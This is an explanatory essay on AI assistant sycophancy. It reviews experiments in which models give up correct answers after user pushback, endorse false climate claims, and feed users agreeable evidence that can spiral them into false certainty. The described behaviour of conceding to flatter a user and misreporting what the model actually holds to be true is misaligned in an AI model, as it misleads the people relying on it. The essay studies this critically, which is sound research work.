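# Do AI assistants' capitulations under pushback change what users believe and decide?

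## What does it mean for a capitulation to change a user's mind?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes give a correct answer and then drop it when the user objects. Researchers class this behaviour under sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism, though they disagree about what the term covers. Laboratories and academic groups measure it with a flip rate, the share of test items on which a model changes its answer after an objection. This doesn't measure the effect on the user, who may believe the new answer, ignore it, or go and check. Psychologists have studied for decades how people take advice, and in the last couple of years several groups have run experiments on sycophantic assistants.

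In an invented example, a user has a recipe that calls for an oven at 180 °C and asks for the temperature in Fahrenheit. The assistant correctly answers 356 °F. The user replies that it should be more like 400. The assistant apologises and agrees that 180 °C is 400 °F.

The user's second message is pushback, meaning an objection to or doubt about the assistant's answer. The apology is a capitulation, because the assistant abandons a correct answer after pushback that gave no good reason to change it. The figure of 400 is the conceded error, the false claim the assistant accepts when it capitulates. If the assistant had kept to 356, with or without showing the arithmetic, it would have held firm.

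### Who was objecting?

The harm from a capitulation depends on what the user believed before objecting. If the user sincerely but wrongly remembers 400, perhaps from another recipe, the assistant's concession confirms a false belief the user already had and withdraws a correction that might have worked.

A testing user has no other figure in mind and asks "are you sure?" only to see whether the assistant will stand by its answer. This person was about to believe the correct figure, 356, so a concession introduces an error. The two kinds of message also seem to affect models differently. In tests on small open models, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that an unexplained "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without favouring any particular alternative, while a message that named a plausible wrong answer shifted the model towards that answer. So a mistaken user will tend to get their own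 error back, while a testing user could get almost any error.

In a version of the example where the user is correct, the assistant first answers 320, the user objects that it should be 356, and the assistant gives way. This change from a wrong answer to a right one after pushback is called self-correction, and it is desirable. An assistant that never changed its answer would have a perfect record on capitulation, but it would not correct its mistake for this user.

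An objection with no argument attached is only modest evidence that the assistant made a mistake, because many users also object to correct answers. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT models, and selected cases where the assistant had openly challenged a position the user held. Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back when an AI judge rated the assistant's position correct, and 23.8% did when the judge rated it wrong. With a second AI judge, on a smaller set, the figures were roughly 14% and 27%.

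*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labels real chats, separating users who only tell the model it is wrong from users who also supply a correction. The labels roughly indicate whether the user has a rival answer, but not whether that answer is true or whether the user believes it.

### What could change

Suppose the mistaken user has just read the apology. Their stated belief is the temperature they would give if asked, 356 or 400. Their confidence is how sure they are of that answer, and their decision is where they set the dial. Any change in these could be brief or lasting, since the user may forget the exchange before they next bake a cake or may convert temperatures wrongly for years.

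These outcomes can change independently. The mistaken user said 400 before the conversation and says 400 after it, so an experimenter who records only stated beliefs would find no change. But the concession may have turned a vague memory into a firm conviction. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured both what participants believed and how strongly they believed it, in a fact-checking task where the AI was always right. Participants' agreement with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and their belief strength shifted towards the extremes of the scale.

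In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for one option, and answered again after each conversation. In the first experiment, a model that had been right in every earlier conversation shifted participants' confidence further towards the option it argued for than a model that had been right half the time (p = .026). The difference in how often participants switched answers was not significant (p = .086). With about 40 people in each group, the experiment may have had too little statistical power to detect a difference in switching, since a two-way choice misses small shifts that a confidence slider records.

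Decisions also need to be measured separately from beliefs. A cook who believes the answer is 400 may still set the oven to 375 to be safe, or may look at a conversion chart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recorded what about 1,500 people chose in economic tasks, most involving real money, and separately asked how certain they were of their choice. Participants made their final choice right after a chat of at most four minutes. Jones and colleagues also collected revised answers right after each conversation, so neither experiment shows whether an effect lasts until the next day.

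### Compared with what?

The capitulation effect is the difference between what a user finally believes or decides when the assistant capitulates and what the same user would have believed or decided had it held firm, all else equal. No one can observe the same user in both situations, so an experimenter has to randomly assign users to one of the two replies and compare the groups. The random assignment should come after the pushback. If it comes earlier, the two assistants may prompt different people to push back, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

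In a made-up example, 100 users who start out wrong object to a correct answer, the assistant concedes, and 85 of them are still wrong afterward. When the assistant holds firm with another 100 such users, 55 are still wrong. The adoption rate, the share of users who leave the conversation holding the conceded error, is 85%. But 55% would have stayed wrong even if the assistant had held firm, because people do not always believe a machine that contradicts them. The capitulation effect is therefore 85 − 55 = 30 percentage points.

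The adoption rate can mislead in the other direction when users are testing the assistant. Suppose that 25 of 100 such users end up wrong after the assistant concedes, and 3 of 100 after it holds firm. The 25% adoption rate looks low, but the concession accounts for 22 of those 25 percentage points.

Many experiments instead use a no-chat control, a group that decides without talking to any assistant. Suppose the example included one, and 90 of its 100 members stayed wrong. With 85 wrong instead of 90, the capitulating assistant looks mildly helpful, presumably because its first answer convinced a few people before it backed down. It still does 30 points worse than an assistant that holds firm. Both comparisons are valid, but the first is for a person deciding whether to consult the assistant at all, and the second is for a laboratory deciding whether to train the behaviour away.

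Conlon and Schwardmann ran three groups in one trial: no chat, an ordinary chat, and a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic. The added sycophancy made a clear difference relative to the ordinary chat, weakening its tendency to draw opposite-leaning people's choices together. Relative to no chat, even the more sycophantic version did not drive those choices apart. A reader shown only one of these comparisons would come away with a different view of how much sycophancy matters. (Their assistant slanted its advice towards the user's leaning. It did not retreat from a correct answer, so these are not capitulation effects.)

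The choice of comparison also affects what counts as harm. Jones and colleagues argue that an unreliable assistant does harm only to the extent that it persuades people to believe something false or take a bad course of action. This seems too narrow for users who are already mistaken. An assistant that concedes to them doesn't persuade them of anything, but a firmer reply might have persuaded them of the truth. That loss is visible only when they are compared with the group that received firm replies.

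A capitulation may also make users doubt the answer the assistant switches to. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a study of how people check chatbot output, quotes a respondent who found it "a bit suspicious when the chatbot starts apologizing" and going along with a complaint without proper reasoning. If enough users react that way and look the answer up, a capitulation could leave them better informed than a firm reply they refuse to believe.

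### From behaviour to harm

Even a large capitulation effect may change few people's beliefs, because it applies only when a user pushes back against a correct answer and the assistant capitulates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users push back in 5% of 10,000 conversations, or 500. In 40% of those, or 200, the assistant's answer was correct and the pushback is wrong. The assistant capitulates in 20% of these 200, or 40. With a capitulation effect of 30 percentage points, 12 people end up with a wrong belief that they would not otherwise have had.

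10,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 12

The result is proportional to each factor. Halving the capitulation rate prevents six wrong beliefs if the effect is 30 points and none if the effect is zero, so a falling capitulation rate alone doesn't show that users are better off.

The evidence covers the capitulation rate far better than anything else in the chain. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) graded 103,939 replies for *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* alone. But the rate varies widely, from 1.3% on easily checked facts in their tests to as much as 27.5% of initially correct judgments in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026). Replacing the 20% with those two rates gives totals from under 1 wrong belief to about 16.

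In logs of real conversations, the frequency of pushback depends heavily on the setting and the definition. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in 15% on average across other kinds of personal guidance. Pushback is probably rarer for simple factual requests, such as unit conversions. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of user messages at later turns, but they also count rephrased requests and requests for missing detail, which are not objections to an answer.

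The example's assumption that 40% of pushback is wrong has weaker support. Huang's rates imply that roughly two-thirds of pushback was against positions that the AI judge considered correct. But that figure covers only cases where the assistant had openly challenged the user, and it depends on the judge's own knowledge.

Anthropic's researchers write that they cannot measure from transcripts what would have happened otherwise, including whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and that transcripts give them little evidence of how people acted afterwards. Only an experiment can measure these effects. The multiplication also leaves out the step from wrong belief to actual harm, and many mistakes do little harm, since most people who overheat an oven just get a dry cake.

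Multiplying the rates also assumes that each one applies to the cases that got through the previous step, and a benchmark average may not. People who object are probably surer of themselves than people who don't, so a firm reply might persuade them less, and the effect could be smaller among them than in a sample of ordinary participants. But they may object mostly on hard questions, where models capitulate more.

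### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have a standard design for measuring how far advice moves people. It goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. A participant, whom they call the judge, gives an answer, receives advice, and then gives a revised answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers summarise the shift as the weight of advice:

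weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

The weight is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it outright. If the cook first guesses 400, hears 356 and settles on 378, the weight is (378 − 400) / (356 − 400) = 0.5.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. People mostly trust their first guess too much, since averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually beats either one. AI advice falls in a similar range. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert in a forecasting task.

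These averages can hide different behaviour. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or that 40% of people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response, but that in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave over 1,100 people identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or other humans. The label affected how often people changed their answer, but those who changed it used the advice in much the same way under either label.

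A worse problem is that the measure is undefined when the assistant capitulates, because its advice then matches the user's own answer. If the cook said 400 and the assistant now says 400 too, the denominator is zero. Researchers often discard cases where the two answers are the same or close. The averages in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, for example, leave out advice within five units of the first forecast. That is reasonable when the question is how far people move, but it excludes the cases that capitulation creates.

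Agreement can make people more confident even when it doesn't change their estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found across six experiments that people were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was close to it, and that closer advice raised their confidence more. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* also argues for measuring confidence alongside best guesses, because agreement from a good advisor barely shifts the guess. However, none of the advisors in those experiments had just changed their minds under pressure, and a user may well discount agreement from an assistant that has.

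One fix is to use the assistant's first answer, 356, as the reference point in both groups. Suppose that mistaken cooks settle on 378 on average after a firm reply and on 389 after a concession. The weights on the original, correct advice are then 0.5 and 0.25, so capitulation lowers the weight by 0.25. Questions with only two possible answers have no distance to divide by, so experimenters count switches instead. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a judge-advisor study with AI advice, asked for a yes-or-no prediction and a seven-point confidence rating both before and after the advice. The confidence ratings would reveal a mistaken user who keeps the same answer but becomes surer of it.

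## How often do assistants give up correct answers?

Researchers can measure the capitulation rate without human participants by sending a model scripted user messages thousands of times and counting how often its answer changes. Published rates range from almost zero to well over half, sometimes for the same model, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the test.

### How a pushback test works

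The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The researcher asks the model a question with a known answer and records the reply.
2. A script sends an objection in the same conversation, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think the answer is C."
3. The model answers again.
4. The researcher checks both answers against the key. With multiple-choice questions a program can compare the letters. With free text, a second language model usually does the grading.

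A test of whether assistants give up correct answers is too easy if the objections are implausible. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) used objections from other language models that had answered the same question differently. The tested models (GPT-4.1 and others of its generation) accepted the rival answer more often when it came as a user's follow-up than when they compared the two answers side by side. So contradiction from a user swayed the models somewhat, regardless of the merits of the rival answer.

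The simplest score is the flip rate:

flip rate = answers that changed / all questions asked

This counts corrections and capitulations alike. To isolate capitulation, the researcher keeps only the questions the model got right at first:

capitulation rate = correct answers that became incorrect / answers that were correct at first

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After the user objects, 12 of the 60 correct answers become wrong, and 10 of the 40 wrong answers become right. The flip rate is 22% (22 of 100 answers), and the capitulation rate is 20% (12 of 60 correct answers). A model that fixed 22 of its mistakes and kept every correct answer would also have a flip rate of 22%.

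Some studies divide the 12 by all 100 questions, which gives 12%. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* uses this method. Six older models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of their answers. Telling the model that it was wrong and that the opposite was true changed between 15.5% and 34%. DeepSeek V3 had the highest correct-to-incorrect rate, at 27.5% of all trials. Its accuracy when asked once was only 51.5%, so it gave up roughly 53% of its correct answers. But 51.5% is about what guessing would give on a two-way question, so those correct answers reflected very little ability to tell genuine reviews from fake ones.

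The study's numbers are also hard to reconcile. On average, 19.4% of trials went from right to wrong and 6.1% went from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by 13.3 points, but the reported drop is 6.3. Both can be true only if the models' first answers were about seven points more accurate in the pushback trials than in the baseline. The contrast between the two objections is probably reliable, but the exact rates are less certain.

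### Facts, puzzles and climate science

Early tests found very high rates. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, reported rates of 57% to 62% on maths problems, though these include changes from wrong to right. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

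The 2026 results depend heavily on the question. Yang and colleagues put 200 questions to eight models, all with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and repeated each question under 13 kinds of pressure. They pooled 17,276 of those conversations to calculate rates for each type of question. On questions with a known answer, a scripted user pushed the same wrong answer three times, and the researchers counted a concession if the model endorsed that answer in its last reply. Models conceded in 1.3% of conversations about facts they could check in one step.

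Models did much worse on logic puzzles. Yang and colleagues wrote two questions for each puzzle, one where a single clue ruled out the user's answer and one where the model had to combine several. Models conceded in 6.4% of conversations on the one-clue questions and 29.7% on the multi-clue questions. When refuting the user took 12 or 16 clues, they conceded in 48.0%. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, conceded in 13.2% of conversations when it took four clues and 66.7% when it took eight.

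Most of these concessions weren't capitulations, though. The researchers judged whether each model could solve a puzzle by its first answers in the other runs of the same question. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310) about hard puzzles they reliably solved, and in 35.5% (114 of 321) about hard puzzles they almost never solved. Models without a correct answer to give up were adopting the answer of the only participant who sounded sure. With reasoning set to the maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never adopted the user's answer in nearly 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations.

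The same eight models endorsed the user's preference in 77.0% of conversations about personal choices. Those questions have no correct answer to give up, but they raise any average that includes them.

*Can we trust AI on climate information?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London released in November 2026, found that current assistants can give up correct answers even on plain facts. According to Global Issues, in *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged answers that 15 models had got right, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, as Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, so the models lost roughly a third of their correct answers.

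Fabricated evidence can't explain most of that loss, because about eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement. Some coverage confuses this figure with the share of all answers that changed. Yang and colleagues saw the same timing, with 84.0% of final concessions first appearing after the first push, but the models they tested almost never gave up a fact.

The scoring may account for part of the difference. Yang and colleagues counted only replies that endorsed the user's wrong answer, but a model that switches to a vague answer can also lose accuracy. The press accounts disagree on whether every model endorsed falsehoods. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that they all eventually did, while Global Issues reports that all gave way but only some endorsed falsehoods. The choice of models could matter too, but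 nobody outside the project can check because the report gives no pushback results by model, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*.

Illingworth tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the same three kinds of pressure, using three false claims about climate change. In 27 conversations, none of the assistants changed its answer at the first objection. But the free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after the user said they were a climate scientist. This was a very small test by one person, but it suggests that the average across the report's 15 models may not describe the assistants most people use.

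Seven older models did badly when researchers repeated false statements to them in long conversations, University of Arizona News reports in *Study* (2026). The models included GPT-3.5, which was the most likely to accept the false statements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the least likely, and GPT-4o. All seven did worse on obscure topics, and some switched between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within a conversation.

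An assistant can concede and later return to the correct answer, so the measured rate depends on when the researcher stops. Yang and colleagues' overall rate is 13.2% if they count only the last reply and 16.5% if they count a concession at any point.

### One model, scores from under 4% to 78%

Claude Sonnet 5 appears in three of the 2026 studies, and its results show how little a single number means. The first study is Yang and colleagues' experiment. In the second, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed each conversation with and without the objection, about 760,000 times across eleven models. Most of their questions asked whether an action in a short story was morally wrong or acceptable, so a changed answer to those questions is a different moral judgment, not an error. The third, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), added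 a contradicting claim to multiple-choice exam questions and varied who made it.

| Study | Question | What the user does | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Easily checked facts | Pushes a wrong answer three times | Under 4% adopted |
| Yang and colleagues | Hard logic puzzles | Pushes a wrong answer three times | 19.2% adopted |
| Huang and Zhang | Moral judgements | Says the answer isn't right | 4.0 points more changes than without the objection |
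| Huang and Zhang | Moral judgements | States the opposite view, fairly confidently | 25.5 points more changes than without the objection |
| Shapira and colleagues | Exam questions, half of them first answered wrongly | States a different answer | 78% adopted |

Question difficulty explains some of this. Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times to see how settled the model's view was. Across ten models, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an average effect about 40 points larger when the model's answers were split than when all 21 agreed. Almost any model will therefore look steady on a benchmark full of easy questions.

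The wording of an objection affects both how often models change their answers and which models change them most. GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdict 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but only 4.7 points more often when the user said "I don't think your answer is right." Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 and 21.7 points respectively. Across ten models, the rankings under these two kinds of objection were practically uncorrelated (−0.01). A laboratory that tests only with "Are you sure?" could therefore misjudge which of its models is steadiest.

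Gupta and colleagues found a flaw in SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before the model answers with objections made after. Its developers concluded that early objections cause more caving, but in the two mildest versions of the script, only the early objection named a particular answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Once both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. The researchers tested small open models with three to eight billion parameters, so the effect sizes may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude, but the flaw is in the script and would affect any model.

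Users can also attach an opinion to the question itself. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 phrasings on 14 open models and about 42,000 factual questions. "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" reduced accuracy the most, by 29 points when X was wrong. It made hardly any difference whether the user claimed to be an expert or admitted to being a novice. This seems inconsistent with Illingworth's experience of ChatGPT and the climate scientist, though nine conversations are weak evidence against 42,000 questions.

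Where a test places its instruction on how to format the reply can affect how often a model caves. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection into the original question, caving on the same 36 questions rose by 19.0 points in one small model and fell by 7.8 in another. Huang and Zhang found that, under pressure, models drifted towards answering "no" to yes/no questions, whatever "no" meant. A benchmark that phrases its question only one way will therefore count some of this drift as a change of mind.

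### Changes that aren't capitulations

Language models pick their words partly at random, and a model that answers twice may change its mind with no objection at all. On the hardest arithmetic in Huang and Zhang's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so as often as 26% of the time. Without a control, all of that would count as sycophancy. Their measure subtracts it:

effect of pushback = share of answers that change with the objection − share that change without it

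Some testers set the model to always give its most likely reply, which can also hide caving. Gupta and colleagues note that a model that caves in 20% of random draws would then appear to cave 0% of the time, because its most likely reply is still to hold firm. To avoid this, they sampled each question 20 times.

Huang and Zhang used arithmetic questions, which have correct answers, so they could tell when a model's change of answer was a correction. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the sum. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under most of the objections, and 85% to 94% of the reworked answers ended up on the correct side. It dropped wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without redoing the sum, and when the user stated an opposing view, it gave up correct answers more often than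 wrong ones. Both models would look unstable if judged by flip rate, though much of Sonnet 4.6's change was self-correction.

The mixture also affects Shapira and colleagues' figure of 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, because in half of their questions the model had been wrong at first and the user suggested the correct answer. Even if Sonnet 5 accepted every correct suggestion, it must have given up its own correct answer for at least 56% of the incorrect ones to reach 78% overall.

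Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim only 21% of the time, but some of that resistance is just reluctance to change its answer. When the same claims came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted 27% of them and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Half of those claims were correct, so Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. A laboratory that trained only for a low flip rate could easily produce more of this reluctance.

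The same doubt applies to the best results so far. Opus 5 barely moved on Huang and Zhang's moral questions. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in their study, changed its verdict twice in 24,000 replays, both times after "Are you sure?" These questions have no answer key, so the results show that the models are steady, but not that they have good reasons to be. The results also don't measure how often the models capitulate on factual questions.

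### The user is a script

All of these studies replace the user with scripted objections, which follow every answer, right or wrong, and don't change with the model's reply. Real users choose when to object, and they read the reply before deciding whether to argue further.

Scoring also leaves out most of what a user would see. In one of Huang and Zhang's arithmetic conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had correctly said that a number was smaller than 93.5, and the user objected. The model replied that it would recalculate "more carefully", showed no new working, and gave 94, which is on the wrong side of 93.5. The test records this as one flip from correct to incorrect. It can't show whether a user would find the talk of recalculation reassuring or notice the missing working and redo the sum.

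## What do users infer from a reversal?

Suppose the cook in the oven example has read the assistant's correction and now thinks there is a 40% chance that 400 °F is right. The cook objects anyway, and the assistant apologises and agrees. How much should this raise the cook's confidence in 400 °F?

That depends on whether the assistant gives way more often to users who are right than to users who are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into a short calculation. It is easiest with odds, where a 40% chance is 2 to 3:

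odds after the concession = odds before × (share of right users it concedes to / share of wrong users it concedes to)

If the assistant concedes to 90% of users who are right and 30% of those who are wrong, the fraction is 3, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the cook's belief rises from 40% to 67%. If the cook thinks it concedes to only 10% of users who are wrong, the fraction is 9 and the belief rises to 86%. If it concedes to everyone, the fraction is 1 and the belief should stay at 40%, regardless of how graciously the assistant apologizes.

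A cook who assumes 10% when the true figure is 30% therefore ends up 19 points too confident after a concession. Firm replies don't make up for this. Over many such conversations with both outcomes, the cook would be right 40% of the time but would, on average, put the chance of being right at 49%. With the correct rates, that average would be exactly 40%. The cook reasons correctly in both cases, and the avoidable error comes from misjudging how readily the assistant yields. A cynic can make the opposite mistake by assuming that the assistant agrees with everyone and so ignoring a concession that was some evidence.

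### How much is a real concession worth?

The two rates in everyday use are unknown, but tests on models suggest that the fraction is usually above 1. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) put language models in the role of a clinician facing simulated patients with diagnoses of their own. Every model except Mistral-7B adopted a patient's correct diagnosis more often than any incorrect one. When the patient named the right answer, Claude Sonnet 5 moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 6.7% of conversations, and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B did so in 51.9%. (A stronger model starts with fewer wrong diagnoses to fix, so these figures don't show which one listens better.)

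When the user gives no reason and names no answer, a concession may be much weaker evidence. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B caved 7.9% of the time and corrected itself 13.4% of the time after the same uninformative challenge. If those are shares of its right and wrong first answers, the fraction is 1.7, which would take the cook from 40% to about 53%. The model had 96 tokens for each reply, roughly 70 words. In most settings with more room to reason, the models in the study corrected themselves more often than they caved. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference, so users can't necessarily make concessions more trustworthy by giving that instruction.

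Visible working is a better sign. In the arithmetic tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the sum when challenged, and most of its reworked answers were correct. Users can also check the working themselves.

An apology is a poor sign even of whether the model has changed its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models reply when users disagree with them. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those kept the original claim, not much less than the 68.1% of replies without an apology. Apologies also became more common as the challenge grew stronger, rising from 22.5% to 42.4%. A user who skims a reply containing "I'm sorry, you're right to question that" could easily think the model had changed its answer when it hadn't.

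The cook's starting belief matters too, but the urge to object is only weak evidence that it is right, because people are evidently quicker to dispute a correct reply they dislike than a mistaken one they like. In the WildChat conversations, Huang found that users disputed only 12.2% of replies that endorsed a position the AI judge considered wrong, well below the rate for challenges the judge considered correct.

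### A reversal is also evidence about the assistant

In practice, a user who sees a reversal can learn about both the answer and the assistant's habits, which the cook has so far treated as known.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users think an assistant is equally likely to be discerning or a pushover. A discerning assistant concedes to 90% of users who are right and 10% of those who are wrong, while a pushover concedes to everyone. The table shows what a perfect reasoner should believe after one concession.

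| User's belief in their own answer before | Belief in their own answer after | Belief that the assistant is discerning (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 45% |
| 40% | 54% | 30% |
| 0% (knows the assistant was right) | 0% | 9% |

The cook who was 40% sure of 400 becomes surer of it and more suspicious of the assistant, and both changes are reasonable. A user who knew the assistant was right and asked "are you sure?" only to test it can tell that it capitulated. Users who are 90% sure of a false answer most need to notice a capitulation, but they have the least reason to suspect one. They learn almost nothing about the assistant from the reversal because, from their point of view, a discerning assistant would probably have agreed too.

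### When the agreement keeps coming

A long conversation can repeat the same mistake many times. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens to someone who reasons correctly but takes each agreeable reply as independent evidence. A neutral source supplies examples drawn from the real world. A sycophantic one supplies examples that would be likely if the user's guess were true. The user updates in the same way in both cases:

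new belief in a guess ∝ old belief × how well the guess predicts the example

Many rounds of examples from a neutral source lead users to the truth. A sycophantic source gives each user examples that fit the guess they voiced, so the first round leaves the average belief across many users unchanged. Each user still grows surer of their own guess as they see more examples.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people first think of a narrower rule in puzzles like this, such as "goes up by 2". When the chatbot showed random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5% of participants found it, compared with 5.9% with GPT-5.1's default behavior and 8.4% with a chatbot instructed to show sequences that fitted the participant's guess. The default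 model raised participants' confidence about as much as overtly sycophantic instructions did.

The experiment supports the idea that poorly chosen examples keep people from the truth, though not every comparison came out as planned. The result with a chatbot instructed to contradict the participant's guess was only 14.1%, not significantly better than the 8.4% with one that confirmed it (p = .143). Neither chatbot took a position and then dropped it, so the experiment can't show how people interpret a reversal.

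Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller model of a conversation to explain cases in which people became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot. The modeled conversation is about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and each round has four steps.

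1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, like two headlines from the day's news.
3. With some fixed probability, the chatbot picks whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
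4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The user starts out giving the true and false answers a 50% chance each, and each headline has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth. If she takes the chatbot at its word, each reply therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of the answer it supports. Twelve more replies for the false answer than for the true one make her 99% sure of the false answer, which the researchers counted as a catastrophic spiral.

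Almost no one spiralled with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. A fully sycophantic chatbot gave the user no information about the world, and she ended up certain of whichever view she had happened to voice early on. Making up random claims did less damage than making up agreeable ones. Preventing the chatbot from lying reduced spiralling but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which true headlines to mention.

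These users did not know that a chatbot could be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knew exactly how the chatbot worked and estimated how sycophantic it was as she went along. She spiralled much less often, but her rate was still above the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, her rate declined because such frequent flattery is easy to detect. She did worse against a chatbot that picked agreeable truths than against one that made things up, presumably because selective truths are harder to spot.

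The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. An informed user, meaning a Bayesian with a correct picture of her source, can mathematically reach 99% certainty of the false answer in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she starts out thinking equally likely. Chandra and colleagues fairly argue that even small increases matter at this scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. But the large failure rates are for the naive user, who, like the cook, reasons flawlessly from a wrong picture of the chatbot, and does so a hundred times over.

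Several assumptions limit what the model can show about real people. The researchers chose its numbers for plausibility, though they report that the general pattern doesn't depend on them. Based on the SycEval benchmark, they suggest that 50% to 70% of real replies may be sycophantic, but Batista and Griffiths note that the models in that benchmark went from right to wrong in only 14.7% of cases. The simulated chatbot also has no view of its own to abandon. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that models of this kind leave out every influence other than the chatbot, so the simulated user never asks a friend, reads a leaflet or finds out that she was wrong.

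### Do people learn that an assistant is unreliable?

Whether people find out that they were wrong matters a great deal. Jones and colleagues varied this in four experiments, all built on the five conversations described earlier. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some conditions and never learned it in others. Over the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

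| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Switched: record always right | Switched: record half right | Switched: record always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations (203 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations (same students, split at random) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor (140 people) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
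| 4, human advisor (123 people) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, which helps explain why so many switched. The third experiment was a harder test for the assistant because participants were on average 95% confident in a correct answer, and the assistant always argued for the wrong one. The third experiment also randomly assigned people to get the correct answers or not, which rules out the possibility that the first two had simply recruited different kinds of people.

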